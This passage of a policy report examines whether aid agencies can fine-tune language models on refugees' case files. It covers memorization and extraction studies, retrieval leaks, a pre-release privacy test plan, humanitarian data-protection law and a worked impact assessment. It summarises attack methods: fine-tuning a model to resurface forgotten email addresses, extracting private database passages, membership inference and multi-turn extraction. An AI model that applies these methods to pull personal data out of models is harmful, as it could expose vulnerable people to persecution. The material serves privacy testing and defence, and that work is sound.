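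Some addresses that the model did not reveal soon after training on them came out when it was tested later in training. These made up as much as a third of all memorized addresses, and the trigger was usually later text containing similar names. When the researchers removed that text and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of 177 of these addresses still came out. If an agency updates its model every few months, training on records of new arrivals with the same surnames and villages could make details of last year's families easier to extract.

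Adding people also raised the risk to those already in the data. A model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while one trained on half revealed 57. For one group that was in both small and large datasets, the number extracted rose by up to 7.5 times.

Removing people had a similar effect. The researchers deleted every address the model had revealed, retrained it from the public version, and found that it now revealed others. It took four rounds of this before the same prompts produced no new addresses. Chance differences between training runs did not explain this, because five models retrained on the full data revealed fewer new addresses. The original model had nearly memorized the newly revealed addresses from the start. If an agency retrains its model after a client asks it to delete her file, it should also test whether the new model reveals information about anyone else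 in the data.

These experiments used only email addresses, which are easy to find and often contain the owner's name. The same limit applies to *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), in which the attacker does the extra training. The researchers first trained models to recall people's email addresses, then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer. The simulated attacker, who had the weights but no real addresses, had the model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the 50 with the highest probability under the model. Across six models, recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. The table gives the results for one of the models, a version of GPT-2.

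| What the model had been through | Addresses recalled before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the targets, then on unrelated text | 42% | 63% |
| Never trained on the targets | 13% | 13% |
| Trained on random codes instead of real addresses, then on unrelated text | 1% | 1% |
| Trained on the targets, then moderate unlearning | 71% | 71% |
| Trained on the targets, then stronger unlearning | 32% | 32% |

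The second row rules out the possibility that the attack merely taught the model how companies build addresses. The attack still gained about 15 points when the 50 guesses concerned people who were not among the targets. But it failed completely on random codes, so a phone number or registration number is probably much safer than an email address built from a name. It also failed after negative preference optimization, the unlearning method that did best in the postcode study, although simply asking the model still produced a third of the addresses. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack gained almost nothing on addresses from outside Enron, which follow no common pattern. Nearly all the evidence comes from one collection of emails.

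### Supplying records only when somebody asks

An agency can use retrieval instead of training, which keeps clients' files in a database and out of the model's weights. Someone who steals only the model learns nothing about the clients. The agency can also delete a file without retraining the model, which avoids the ripple effects of retraining.

Retrieval's largest advantage over fine-tuning is control over who sees what. Everybody who uses a fine-tuned model uses the same weights, so a temporary volunteer can in principle extract traces of any file it was trained on. A retrieval program can limit its search to files the person asking has permission to open, and the model can't reveal a record it never received. If the agency doesn't set up those permissions, retrieval is worse than fine-tuning, because the database contains every file word for word. *The Good and The Bad* (2024) describes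 experiments in which users got a system to repeat private passages from its database. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen found in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) that a suitable question could reveal whether the database contained a given document. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed 72 papers in *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) and found that leaks can start in the stored data, the retrieved passages or the user's own questions, and that few of the proposed remedies are mature.

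The other risk depends on who runs the model. If a company runs it, each question sends somebody's file to the company's servers, where it may stay in the logs. *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025) argues that opting out of training gives limited protection because the provider may still keep the text. It proposes using a small local model to remove sensitive details from each request before sending it, which has all the difficulties of redaction. An agency that runs an open model on its own server avoids sending files to a provider but still has to protect its own logs.

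A model that uses retrieval still holds whatever it memorized before the agency got it. Retrieval makes that material harder to extract, but less so in long conversations. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract real contact details from three open models over ten-turn conversations, using a database of Wikipedia articles that contained none of the details. Retrieval cut the leaks by 74 to 83% when the system discarded each exchange before the next, but by only 26 to 38% when it kept the conversation. Keeping even one previous exchange removed most of the benefit. Random passages often worked nearly as well as relevant ones, so much of the protection came from having more text in the request.

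Fine-tuning still performs better for some jobs, mainly sorting text into an organisation's own categories with a model small enough to run locally:

- In *ChestPheNoT* (2026), a trained model with 3 billion parameters labelled radiology reports about as well as or better than general models with over 70 billion that had one worked example in the prompt.
- In *PVminerLLM* (2026), fine-tuned models of several sizes found many more of the themes in patients' own writing than prompted ones did.
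- In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026), a tuned model with 4 billion parameters chose the right urgency level for 66% of emergency patients, against 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. The tuned models did worse than Sonnet at predicting the diagnosis.

Stronger commercial models have come out since, so the last comparison may no longer hold. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), extra training improved some local models and made others worse. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to prepare for unusual cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* cites a fine-tuned model that ranked the right disease first 48% of the time for diseases in its training data, but 7% of the time for others. A retrieval system ranked the right disease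 first 14% of the time for those other diseases.

Few of these studies compared fine-tuning with retrieval directly. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), who systematically reviewed both methods in clinical use, consider it still unclear how their effectiveness compares. A reasonable rule for an agency is to use retrieval for questions about particular people and consider fine-tuning only for labelling, where the model's output contains no details from the file. Even then, the agency should first check whether a prompted model is good enough.

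### A test before release

The test has to begin before training, because some of the evidence can't be created afterwards.

1. **Hold some people out.** Staff choose clients at random and leave them out of the training data. They should hold out whole families, since a sister's file may describe the same events.
2. **Plant canaries.** The invented records should look like real ones, with names in the clients' languages. Some should appear once and others as often as the most frequently mentioned clients. Staff keep a second set of canaries out of training for comparison.
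3. **Try extraction.** Testers use several search methods and hold long conversations as well as asking single questions. They give the model as much background as a relative or official would have, and ask the original model the same things. They should count only details that were not already in the request. Khaderi and colleagues found that 29 to 53% of apparent leaks were copies of something the attacker had typed.
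4. **Run membership tests.** Testers compare real members with the held-out people and report how many members they identify at a very low rate of false alarms, separately for small groups.
5. **Test the version that staff will use.** This means the compressed model with its filter. If the agency plans to share the weights, or fears that someone will seize them, testers should also attack the model without the filter.

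The agency has to do all this on its own machines, because the test uses the real files.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it appears. If a fraction p of people are exposed and testers check n people chosen at random, they find no leak with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

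With 300 people, p is about 1%. The table applies this to a file of 50,000 people.

| People tested, no leaks found | Highest rate still plausible | People who could be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The calculation requires independent trials. Asking 100 questions about each of three clients counts as three trials, not 300. The extra questions make testers more likely to find a leak about those three, but provide no information about the other 49,997 clients.

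A random sample can also miss the people in most danger. If 200 of the 50,000 belong to a persecuted minority, there is a 30% chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them. Testers should check all 200, which is feasible because an automated test of one person takes little time. An agency with enough computing power could test everyone in the file, and then it would not need to estimate a rate for that attack.

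To measure how many members a membership test identifies at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, testers need several thousand people whose records were not used in training, because 3,000 would produce only three false alarms. The Lebanese helpline had 383 usable calls in total. An organisation of that size can't show by testing that its model is safe, so it would have to rely on other protections or not release the model.

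Repeated trials cannot cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent improvement in testing, which puts similar text in the request and measures how much this helps the model predict a record. The similar text helps little if the record was in the training data, because the model has already learned it. The test identified training records much better than earlier tests that had no access to the weights, especially at low false alarm rates. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which used canaries to study fine-tuning, cautions that such measurements are not privacy guarantees for natural records.

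An agency that keeps its model can test it again when a better attack appears, and withdraw it if it fails. It can't withdraw weights it has published, which matters because a child in a registration file may need protection for decades. Retesting also requires the agency to keep a list of whose records were in the training data and whose were held out. A hostile party would want that list more than the model, so the agency should keep it with the case files and never release it with the weights.

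## Do humanitarian data-protection rules allow this kind of training?

No humanitarian rule seems to forbid fine-tuning on personal records outright, but the rules appear to exclude the easiest approach, in which an agency trains on its raw case files simply because it has them. People gave the agency their details to get food, shelter, legal status or protection, and data-protection rules limit what else it may do with them. An agency could therefore have had no right to train a model even if thorough testing found no leaks.

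### Which rules apply to whom

The answer depends first on what kind of organisation holds the files. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter in the 2024 Red Cross handbook on data protection, distinguishes charities from international organisations such as UN agencies. Charities must obey national law as well as their own policies and contracts. International organisations have legal immunity so that governments can't interfere with their work, and they write their own data rules and enforce them internally.

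The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies its own data-protection rules to everything it does, and its Data Protection Office approves new databases and handles objections. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, adopted a single policy in 2022 for the personal data of everyone it deals with, as Buyukyagcioglu and Maury describe. UNHCR's *Data Protection Agreement* extends those standards by contract to the organisations that work for it.

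| Organisation | Rules it must follow | Who hears a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Its own rules on personal data | Its Data Protection Office, then its Data Protection Commission |
| UN Secretariat, including the humanitarian office | A 2024 policy that puts the UN's 2018 privacy principles into effect | The official responsible for the data, then an internal committee |
| UNHCR | Its 2022 policy | UNHCR itself |
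| Charity based in the European Union | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A national regulator or a court |
| Local partner of UNHCR | National law, plus UNHCR's standards by contract | UNHCR, and a regulator or court if the country has a working one |

The GDPR covers an EU charity's work even when it registers people in Lebanon or Chad. Britain has kept a very similar law.

Other documents, including the Red Cross handbook, are only guidance. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum where UN agencies and charities coordinate, endorsed guidance on data responsibility in 2021 and revised it in 2023, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. OCHA then updated its own guidelines to match that guidance and the UN policy. Since January 2025, OCHA's guidelines have covered the operational data it manages and data that others handle in activities it coordinates, such as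 needs assessments.

Policies written for AI are newer. The ICRC adopted one in 2024, and UNHCR (2025) set out its approach the following August, promising to do an AI impact assessment when planning each project. But the surveys of aid workers found that few aid organisations have an AI policy, so most that consider fine-tuning will have to apply general data rules to it.

### Is training a new purpose?

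Under the principle of purpose limitation, an agency must state why it is collecting data and may use them only for that purpose or a compatible one. According to the handbook, compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what the person would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the person, and what safeguards exist.

*Basic Principles of Data Protection* gives two examples. An agency that collected data to provide food and shelter may also use that data to plan medical services for the same people. However, it must aggregate or anonymise the data before using it to plan next year's budget.

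Fine-tuning a model to sort protection interviews by urgency looks more like the first example. In a protection interview, a caseworker records threats, violence or detention to decide what help somebody needs, and the model would serve the same purpose. A woman who describes her brother's arrest probably expects a lawyer or doctor to read her account, but she is much less likely to expect it to train a model that other offices will use for years.

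The main difficulty is the risk to the people in the records. Marelli argues in the handbook's chapter on AI that further use is not compatible if it creates new risks for the person or if the risks outweigh the benefits. A model that memorizes details creates a new risk because it can be shared in places where the files never would be. On a strict reading, training is therefore compatible only if the agency can show that it adds almost no risk. *Basic Principles of Data Protection* is slightly more lenient, since it treats new risks as a reason a use "may not" be compatible and leaves the decision to each case.

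Whom the tool is meant to serve also matters. UNHCR uses AI to look for irregularities in registration and resettlement data, partly to catch people who misrepresent their circumstances. This protects aid for others, but the people it flags could lose their rations or resettlement places, and under the handbook a use isn't compatible if it may harm the person who supplied the data.

Both the handbook and the GDPR give scientific research more leeway. A study like the one at the Lebanese helpline could rely on this more easily than an agency that uses a similar tool every day. The handbook does not discourage training, and Marelli recommends considering models built only from humanitarian data, because models trained on ordinary conditions perform poorly in emergencies.

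### Why consent is doubtful

An agency also needs a legal basis, which is a recognised reason that makes a use of personal data lawful. Marelli points out that it needs one for training the model, another for running it on new cases, and a third if the model keeps learning from those cases.

Consent may be a poor legal basis for using aid recipients' records. The United Nations (2024) policy for its Secretariat defines consent as a "freely given, specific and informed" agreement. A mother registering for rations has little freedom to refuse if she believes the officer will take offence, and she may not believe him if he says her answer won't matter. CartONG, a French organisation that advises charities on data, recommends a different legal basis whenever people don't have a real choice.

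Informing people is also difficult because published leak rates differ so widely that an officer with ten minutes per family can't explain which one applies. Marelli suggests telling people the result of the impact assessment and using a simulation to show them what could happen to their data. That might work for adults with time and a good interpreter. It is harder with children, since a six-year-old's file may still matter when she is 40. UNHCR has separate guidance on seeking agreement from children and from people with mental health conditions.

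Even valid consent must be reversible, and nobody can withdraw a record from a copy of the weights that somebody else holds.

Consent to training could be more genuine than consent to registration. An agency can't deliver rations without a list of recipients, but it can deliver them without training a model, so refusing need not affect a person's aid. The agency could wait until it has decided on aid, have someone with no say in the case ask for consent, and hide the answers from caseworkers. The people who agree would probably differ from those who refuse, though. If the most frightened people refuse, the training data will include fewer of the cases where the model's mistakes are most dangerous.

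### What organisations use instead

Most agencies use other legal bases for much of their work. The table shows how well the main ones fit.

| Legal basis | Delivering aid | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Vital interest: the use is necessary to protect somebody's life, health, safety or dignity | Usually fits in an emergency | Rarely fits, because nobody's life depends on a particular training run |
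| Public interest: the use is necessary for a mandate set in law | Fits UN agencies and the Red Cross | Possible, but a contractor can't borrow the agency's mandate |
| Legitimate interest: the use serves the organisation's work and the person's rights do not outweigh it | Often fits | Possible where the danger to people is small |
| Consent | Doubtful | Possible if the agency asks separately and refusal costs nothing |

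The requirement that data use be "necessary" excludes many projects. CartONG's *Legal bases for Data processing* explains that an organisation has no legal basis for most uses of data if it could reasonably achieve the same purpose without the data. If a prompted model sorts interviews almost as well as a fine-tuned one, fine-tuning is hard to justify as necessary.

The GDPR also requires an extra justification for using data on health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions, and legitimate interest does not qualify. CartONG notes that an organisation can't invoke vital interest for such data if the person is able to consent. An interview about persecution consists largely of this kind of information. A European charity must therefore rely mainly on explicit consent, or on a national law that permits the research or public task in question.

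The UN Secretariat's policy has no such second test. It classes migration status as sensitive, which would cover practically every refugee's record, but it requires an impact assessment for sensitive data instead. The policy lists seven legal bases, including any mandate from an intergovernmental body. A UN office could therefore lawfully train a model on interviews that a European charity in the same camp could not use. The danger to the refugees would be the same whichever organization trained the model.

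### Minimization, deletion and the right to object

**Data minimization** requires an agency to use no more personal data than its purpose needs. Marelli suggests that developers start with a small dataset, test the model, and add more data only if it performs badly. This exposes fewer people, but models tend to memorize each record more strongly when the dataset is small, and differential privacy works best with many records. It would often be better to keep the same number of people in the dataset and reduce what the model learns about each person. For example, a model that sorts interviews by urgency doesn't need surnames or dates of birth.

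Retention rules require an agency to set how long it will keep each type of data, then delete the data or justify an extension. *Basic Principles of Data Protection* extends this to every copy, including those that partners hold. If fragments of an interview remain in a model's weights, the agency has arguably not finished deleting it. A practical solution is to give the model an expiry date. If the agency retrains its adapter from current files every six months and destroys the old one, a deleted file stays in use for at most six months, though copies outside the agency's control will last longer.

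One reason to keep training data for longer, according to Marelli, is that investigators may need it to find out why a model is biased. Testing for leaks also requires a list of the people whose records the agency used. An agency has to weigh these needs against the danger of keeping the files, and the best compromise is probably a short audit period with a fixed end. Marelli suggests two years as an initial period.

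People can also ask an agency to erase their data, but the handbook allows the agency to refuse if it suspects the person was pressured into asking and erasure would leave them unprotected. For example, an abusive husband might force his wife to request deletion of the file that documents his violence.

The right to object to a use of one's data varies a good deal:

- Under the GDPR, once somebody objects to a use that rests on legitimate or public interest, the organisation has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.
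- Under the UN Secretariat's policy, the person has to show that the request is well founded. Officials can refuse one that is "too onerous to comply with given existing resources", and retraining a model might well qualify. The person then has 30 days to ask for a review by a committee, which makes a recommendation to a senior official.

Refugees can't use either procedure unless they know about the training. The agency therefore needs to announce it well before it starts, in the languages people speak, and say how to opt out. If someone objects before training, the agency only has to delete one row from a table, but after training it may have to train a new model and test it again.

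### Doing no harm

The last principle can override the others. An agency with a compatible purpose, a legal basis and a retention schedule may still have to stop because the project could get somebody killed. Marelli advises against going ahead if re-identification is a strong possibility, unless the agency can change the method to remove that risk. The chapter also warns that anonymising data is not always a reliable "exit strategy" from data-protection duties, which fits the evidence on redacted interviews.

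Humanitarian rules are broader than the GDPR. The UN policy also covers "non-personal data in a sensitive context", meaning information that identifies nobody but could endanger a group. It would apply to a model that reveals which villages hid deserters, even if no individual's details had leaked. The GDPR protects only identifiable people, so a European charity could fully comply with it and still put a village in danger.

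The UN policy also requires an impact assessment whenever an office uses AI to process data, and the assessment must cover the option of not processing the data at all.

### When the model itself is personal data

These rules clearly apply to the files and to the training. Whether they also apply to the finished model depends on whether it counts as personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

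In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected any general rule that language models contain no personal data, as Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year. The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that queries could bring out such data, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

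The Board expects developers to document how they selected and filtered the data, how they limited memorization, and how well the model resisted current attacks, including membership inference. By this standard, a model trained for several passes on raw interviews would almost certainly be personal data, because membership tests work well on such models. There is a good case that a model with a strict person-level guarantee of differential privacy is anonymous. Many realistic projects fall between these two cases, and a small charity doesn't have enough records to prove by testing that the chance of a leak is insignificant.

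Any test of whether someone else could identify the people in aid records has to consider a security service with a population register. A regulator used to thinking about curious customers might set too weak a standard.

If the model is personal data, sending it to a partner abroad counts as an international transfer of personal data, and the theft of a laptop containing it is a data breach. Requests for erasure also apply to the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, though the training still needed a legal basis. According to the Board, a regulator can order a developer who trained a model unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the model, but if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The opinion does not cover sensitive categories of data or compatible purposes, which are the hardest questions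 for a charity.

The law has moved since then, mostly towards judging identifiability from the point of view of whoever holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on written comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. An EU agency had replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that such data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient could identify the people who wrote the comments. The agency could identify them, so it still had to tell them beforehand who would receive their comments. An aid agency that replaces names with codes in interviews and sends them to a developer is in a similar position.

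Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR. Under its draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The draft would also confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set if developers had tried to remove them. Parliament and national governments can change the proposal, so agencies should check the final text before relying on it. The proposed definition would be a poor guide to safety in aid work, because a contractor who can't identify anyone in a model could treat it as ordinary software even if a nearby army could identify many people.

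Courts have also disagreed about whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models counted as copies inside the models. That month the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Both are copyright cases and don't settle the question for personal data, but the Munich reasoning would be easy to apply to a memorized phone number.

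### The case for refusing, and what it costs

Few humanitarian organisations publicly argue that nobody should ever train AI on such records, but the ICRC leans that way. Its AI policy requires staff to abstain from AI when they lack effective safeguards against harm (Devidal, 2024, *Trying to square the circle*). Staehelin (2025), in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, repeated that the ICRC would use AI only where it truly adds value. The ICRC does not ban AI altogether, and it uses image recognition to help identify missing people from photographs of documents and military tags.

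The argument for refusing rests on who benefits and who bears the risk. A refugee whose case closed last year gets nothing from a model trained on her interview, but she could be identified for as long as a copy exists. She couldn't freely refuse when she gave the interview, and the agency can't undo a leak. If people hear that interviews are used to train AI, they may also leave out facts that would have won them protection. Devidal adds that an agency's choice of AI supplier can affect how the parties to a conflict see the agency.

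Other organisations would train under strict conditions. Those in Marelli's chapter include a defined purpose, an assessment before the work starts, contracts that keep suppliers from using the data commercially, and security measures such as differential privacy. If an agency doubts that a supplier will keep humanitarian data separate from its own business, Marelli advises calling off the project. UNHCR commits to similar conditions and prefers open-source tools where feasible. In a July explainer, UNHCR (2026) warns that a leak from AI with access to its internal systems could threaten refugees' lives.

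Refusing to allow this training also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. UNHCR conducts about 25,000 interviews a year to decide who is a refugee, and they last three hours on average. It estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 15 people. Officers who don't have to type could also listen better, and a fuller record helps an applicant challenge a wrong decision. The estimate comes from a document seeking funding for a tool UNHCR was still building, and it leaves out drawbacks that Devidal lists, such as dependence on a supplier and the cost of specialists, computing and training. Even a third of the estimated saving would matter to people waiting in camps.

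The strongest argument for this kind of training is that commercial tools work poorly in languages with little recorded text. Haas (2025) points out in *How AI learns, and what it misses* that much of the data behind AI was never meant for humanitarian use. In Iraq, UNHCR is building a model to transcribe interviews in Sorani, a Kurdish language. If agencies refuse to train anything, speakers of such languages will keep getting worse service than speakers of Arabic or French.

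A transcription model needs to learn how Sorani sounds, which doesn't require the life stories of people in hiding. Marelli describes a UN project in Uganda that turned public radio broadcasts into searchable text. Agencies could use broadcasts, or pay volunteers to act out invented interviews with the same microphones, interpreters and background noise. These recordings wouldn't fully capture how people speak when frightened, so the model might still do worse on the interviews where accuracy matters most. That gap is worth measuring before anyone uses real interviews to close it.

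The case for fine-tuning on the content of interviews is weaker, because fine-tuning has to outperform a prompted model, as it did with the New York outreach notes. Vinck and Pham call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", and budget cuts push agencies to consider risks they would otherwise reject. But a lack of money doesn't give an agency a legal basis for taking those risks.

Both sides mostly accept that a leak would be terrible and that delay is harmful. They disagree about how likely a leak is once safeguards are in place, and whether a safer method would work nearly as well. An agency can use its own data to test the second question before it trains anything.

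### A say for the people in the files

People whose lives depend on a decision have a claim to take part in it, and the official documents accept this in principle. UNHCR promises that displaced people will help design its AI projects and wants them to take part in assessing the risks. Marelli suggests public registers of the most important systems, published impact assessments, and briefings for representatives of the groups affected, but neither these measures nor UNHCR's would give people the power to refuse.

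The people who help design a tool are also usually not the people whose records trained it. A UNHCR innovation officer says in the agency's 2026 explainer, "Users know best what is needed." That is sensible advice for a chatbot on asylum procedure, but the users of an interview-sorting tool are caseworkers, and the refugees in its training data may have left the country by the time anyone builds it.

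Consulting representatives can also be a problem, because a camp committee may consist of older men, some with links to the armed group that other residents fled, and it can't speak for a woman hiding from her husband. An agency would do better to ask small groups separately and in private, including people who have resettled somewhere safe and can speak more freely. It should ask what they would want rather than assume that they would refuse. Somebody who has waited three years for a decision might accept a small risk to speed up other people's cases, though a member of a persecuted minority might not accept any risk. If a group objects, the agency can usually leave its members' records out, although the tool may then work less well for them.

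### One impact assessment, worked through

A hypothetical charity based in the EU works in a country that borders a dictatorship. It has records of protection interviews with 5,000 people who have reported threats, and it interviews 2,000 more people a year. About 100 of those 2,000 need help within days, but interviews wait an average of 12 days before a caseworker reads them. The charity wants a model that moves urgent interviews to the front of the queue. Caseworkers would still read every interview.

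Merely being in these files is dangerous, because the charity interviews only people who report threats. The hostile parties are some of the refugees' relatives and the government across the border, which has local informants.

The handbook offers a scoring method. For each danger, assessors rate from 1 to 4 how probable it is and what share of the people it could affect, and a table combines the two into a likelihood score of up to 15. They then rate how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to reverse, which gives a severity score of up to 12. The charity compares four options:

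| Option | Main danger | Probability | Share affected | Likelihood (of 15) | Severity (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without a tool | An urgent case waits too long | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Fine-tune on raw interviews to write summaries, with a copy in every field office | The government identifies interviewees | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Fine-tune on rewritten interviews to give only an urgency label, on one server in Europe | The government identifies interviewees | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
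| Prompt an unchanged open model on the same server | An intruder reads interviews in the logs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Severity is at its maximum in every row because somebody could die, and safeguards can only make that less likely. Doing nothing (the first row) is not automatically the safe choice, because it has a higher likelihood score than either of the last two options.

Because the scale measures the share of people affected, it can understate the risk to a small group. Suppose 150 of the 5,000 people belong to a persecuted minority and a leak would expose only them. They are 3% of the total, so the score for share is 1. If the charity assesses them as a separate group, the leak would expose the whole group and the score for share is 4. With a probability score of 2, the likelihood score rises from 2 to 7. The charity should therefore score each small group separately.

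The second option fails immediately. The charity then has to estimate how much the third option, fine-tuning, would gain over the fourth, prompting. In a test on old interviews that staff have already sorted, a prompted model finds 70% of the urgent ones. Staff hope fine-tuning would raise this to 85%, which would bring 15 more urgent cases a year to the front of the queue. If one in ten of those people would otherwise come to serious harm, fine-tuning would prevent 1.5 cases of serious harm a year.

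Against this, the charity estimates that if the government got hold of the model and used it, 1% of the 5,000 people, or 50, would come to serious harm. Fine-tuning then does more good than harm only if the yearly chance of this is below

$$\frac{15 \times 0.10}{5{,}000 \times 0.01} = \frac{1.5}{50} = 3\%$$

If the government could harm 10% of the people instead of 1%, the chance would have to be below 0.3%. Nobody at the charity can tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% risk. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses the decision depends on. But it treats all harm as interchangeable, although the people who would benefit are new arrivals and the people at risk are mostly earlier clients who gain nothing.

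The GDPR gives a clearer answer. The interviews are full of political opinions, ethnic origins and medical details, and rewriting them reduces the chance of identification without removing it. The charity would therefore need explicit consent or a national law that covers the project. It would also struggle to show that the training is necessary when a prompted model finds most of the urgent cases. If a serious risk remained after all the safeguards, the charity would have to consult its regulator before starting.

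The charity therefore chooses the prompted model, deletes the logs after a week, and tells interviewees that software helps to order the queue. It also records what would change its decision. For example, if a trial found that the prompted model caught only 8 of 20 urgent interviews in one minority language, the charity would first pay speakers of that language to write invented interviews and fine-tune a model on them. If that also failed, it would ask former clients who have resettled in safe countries whether it could use their interviews.
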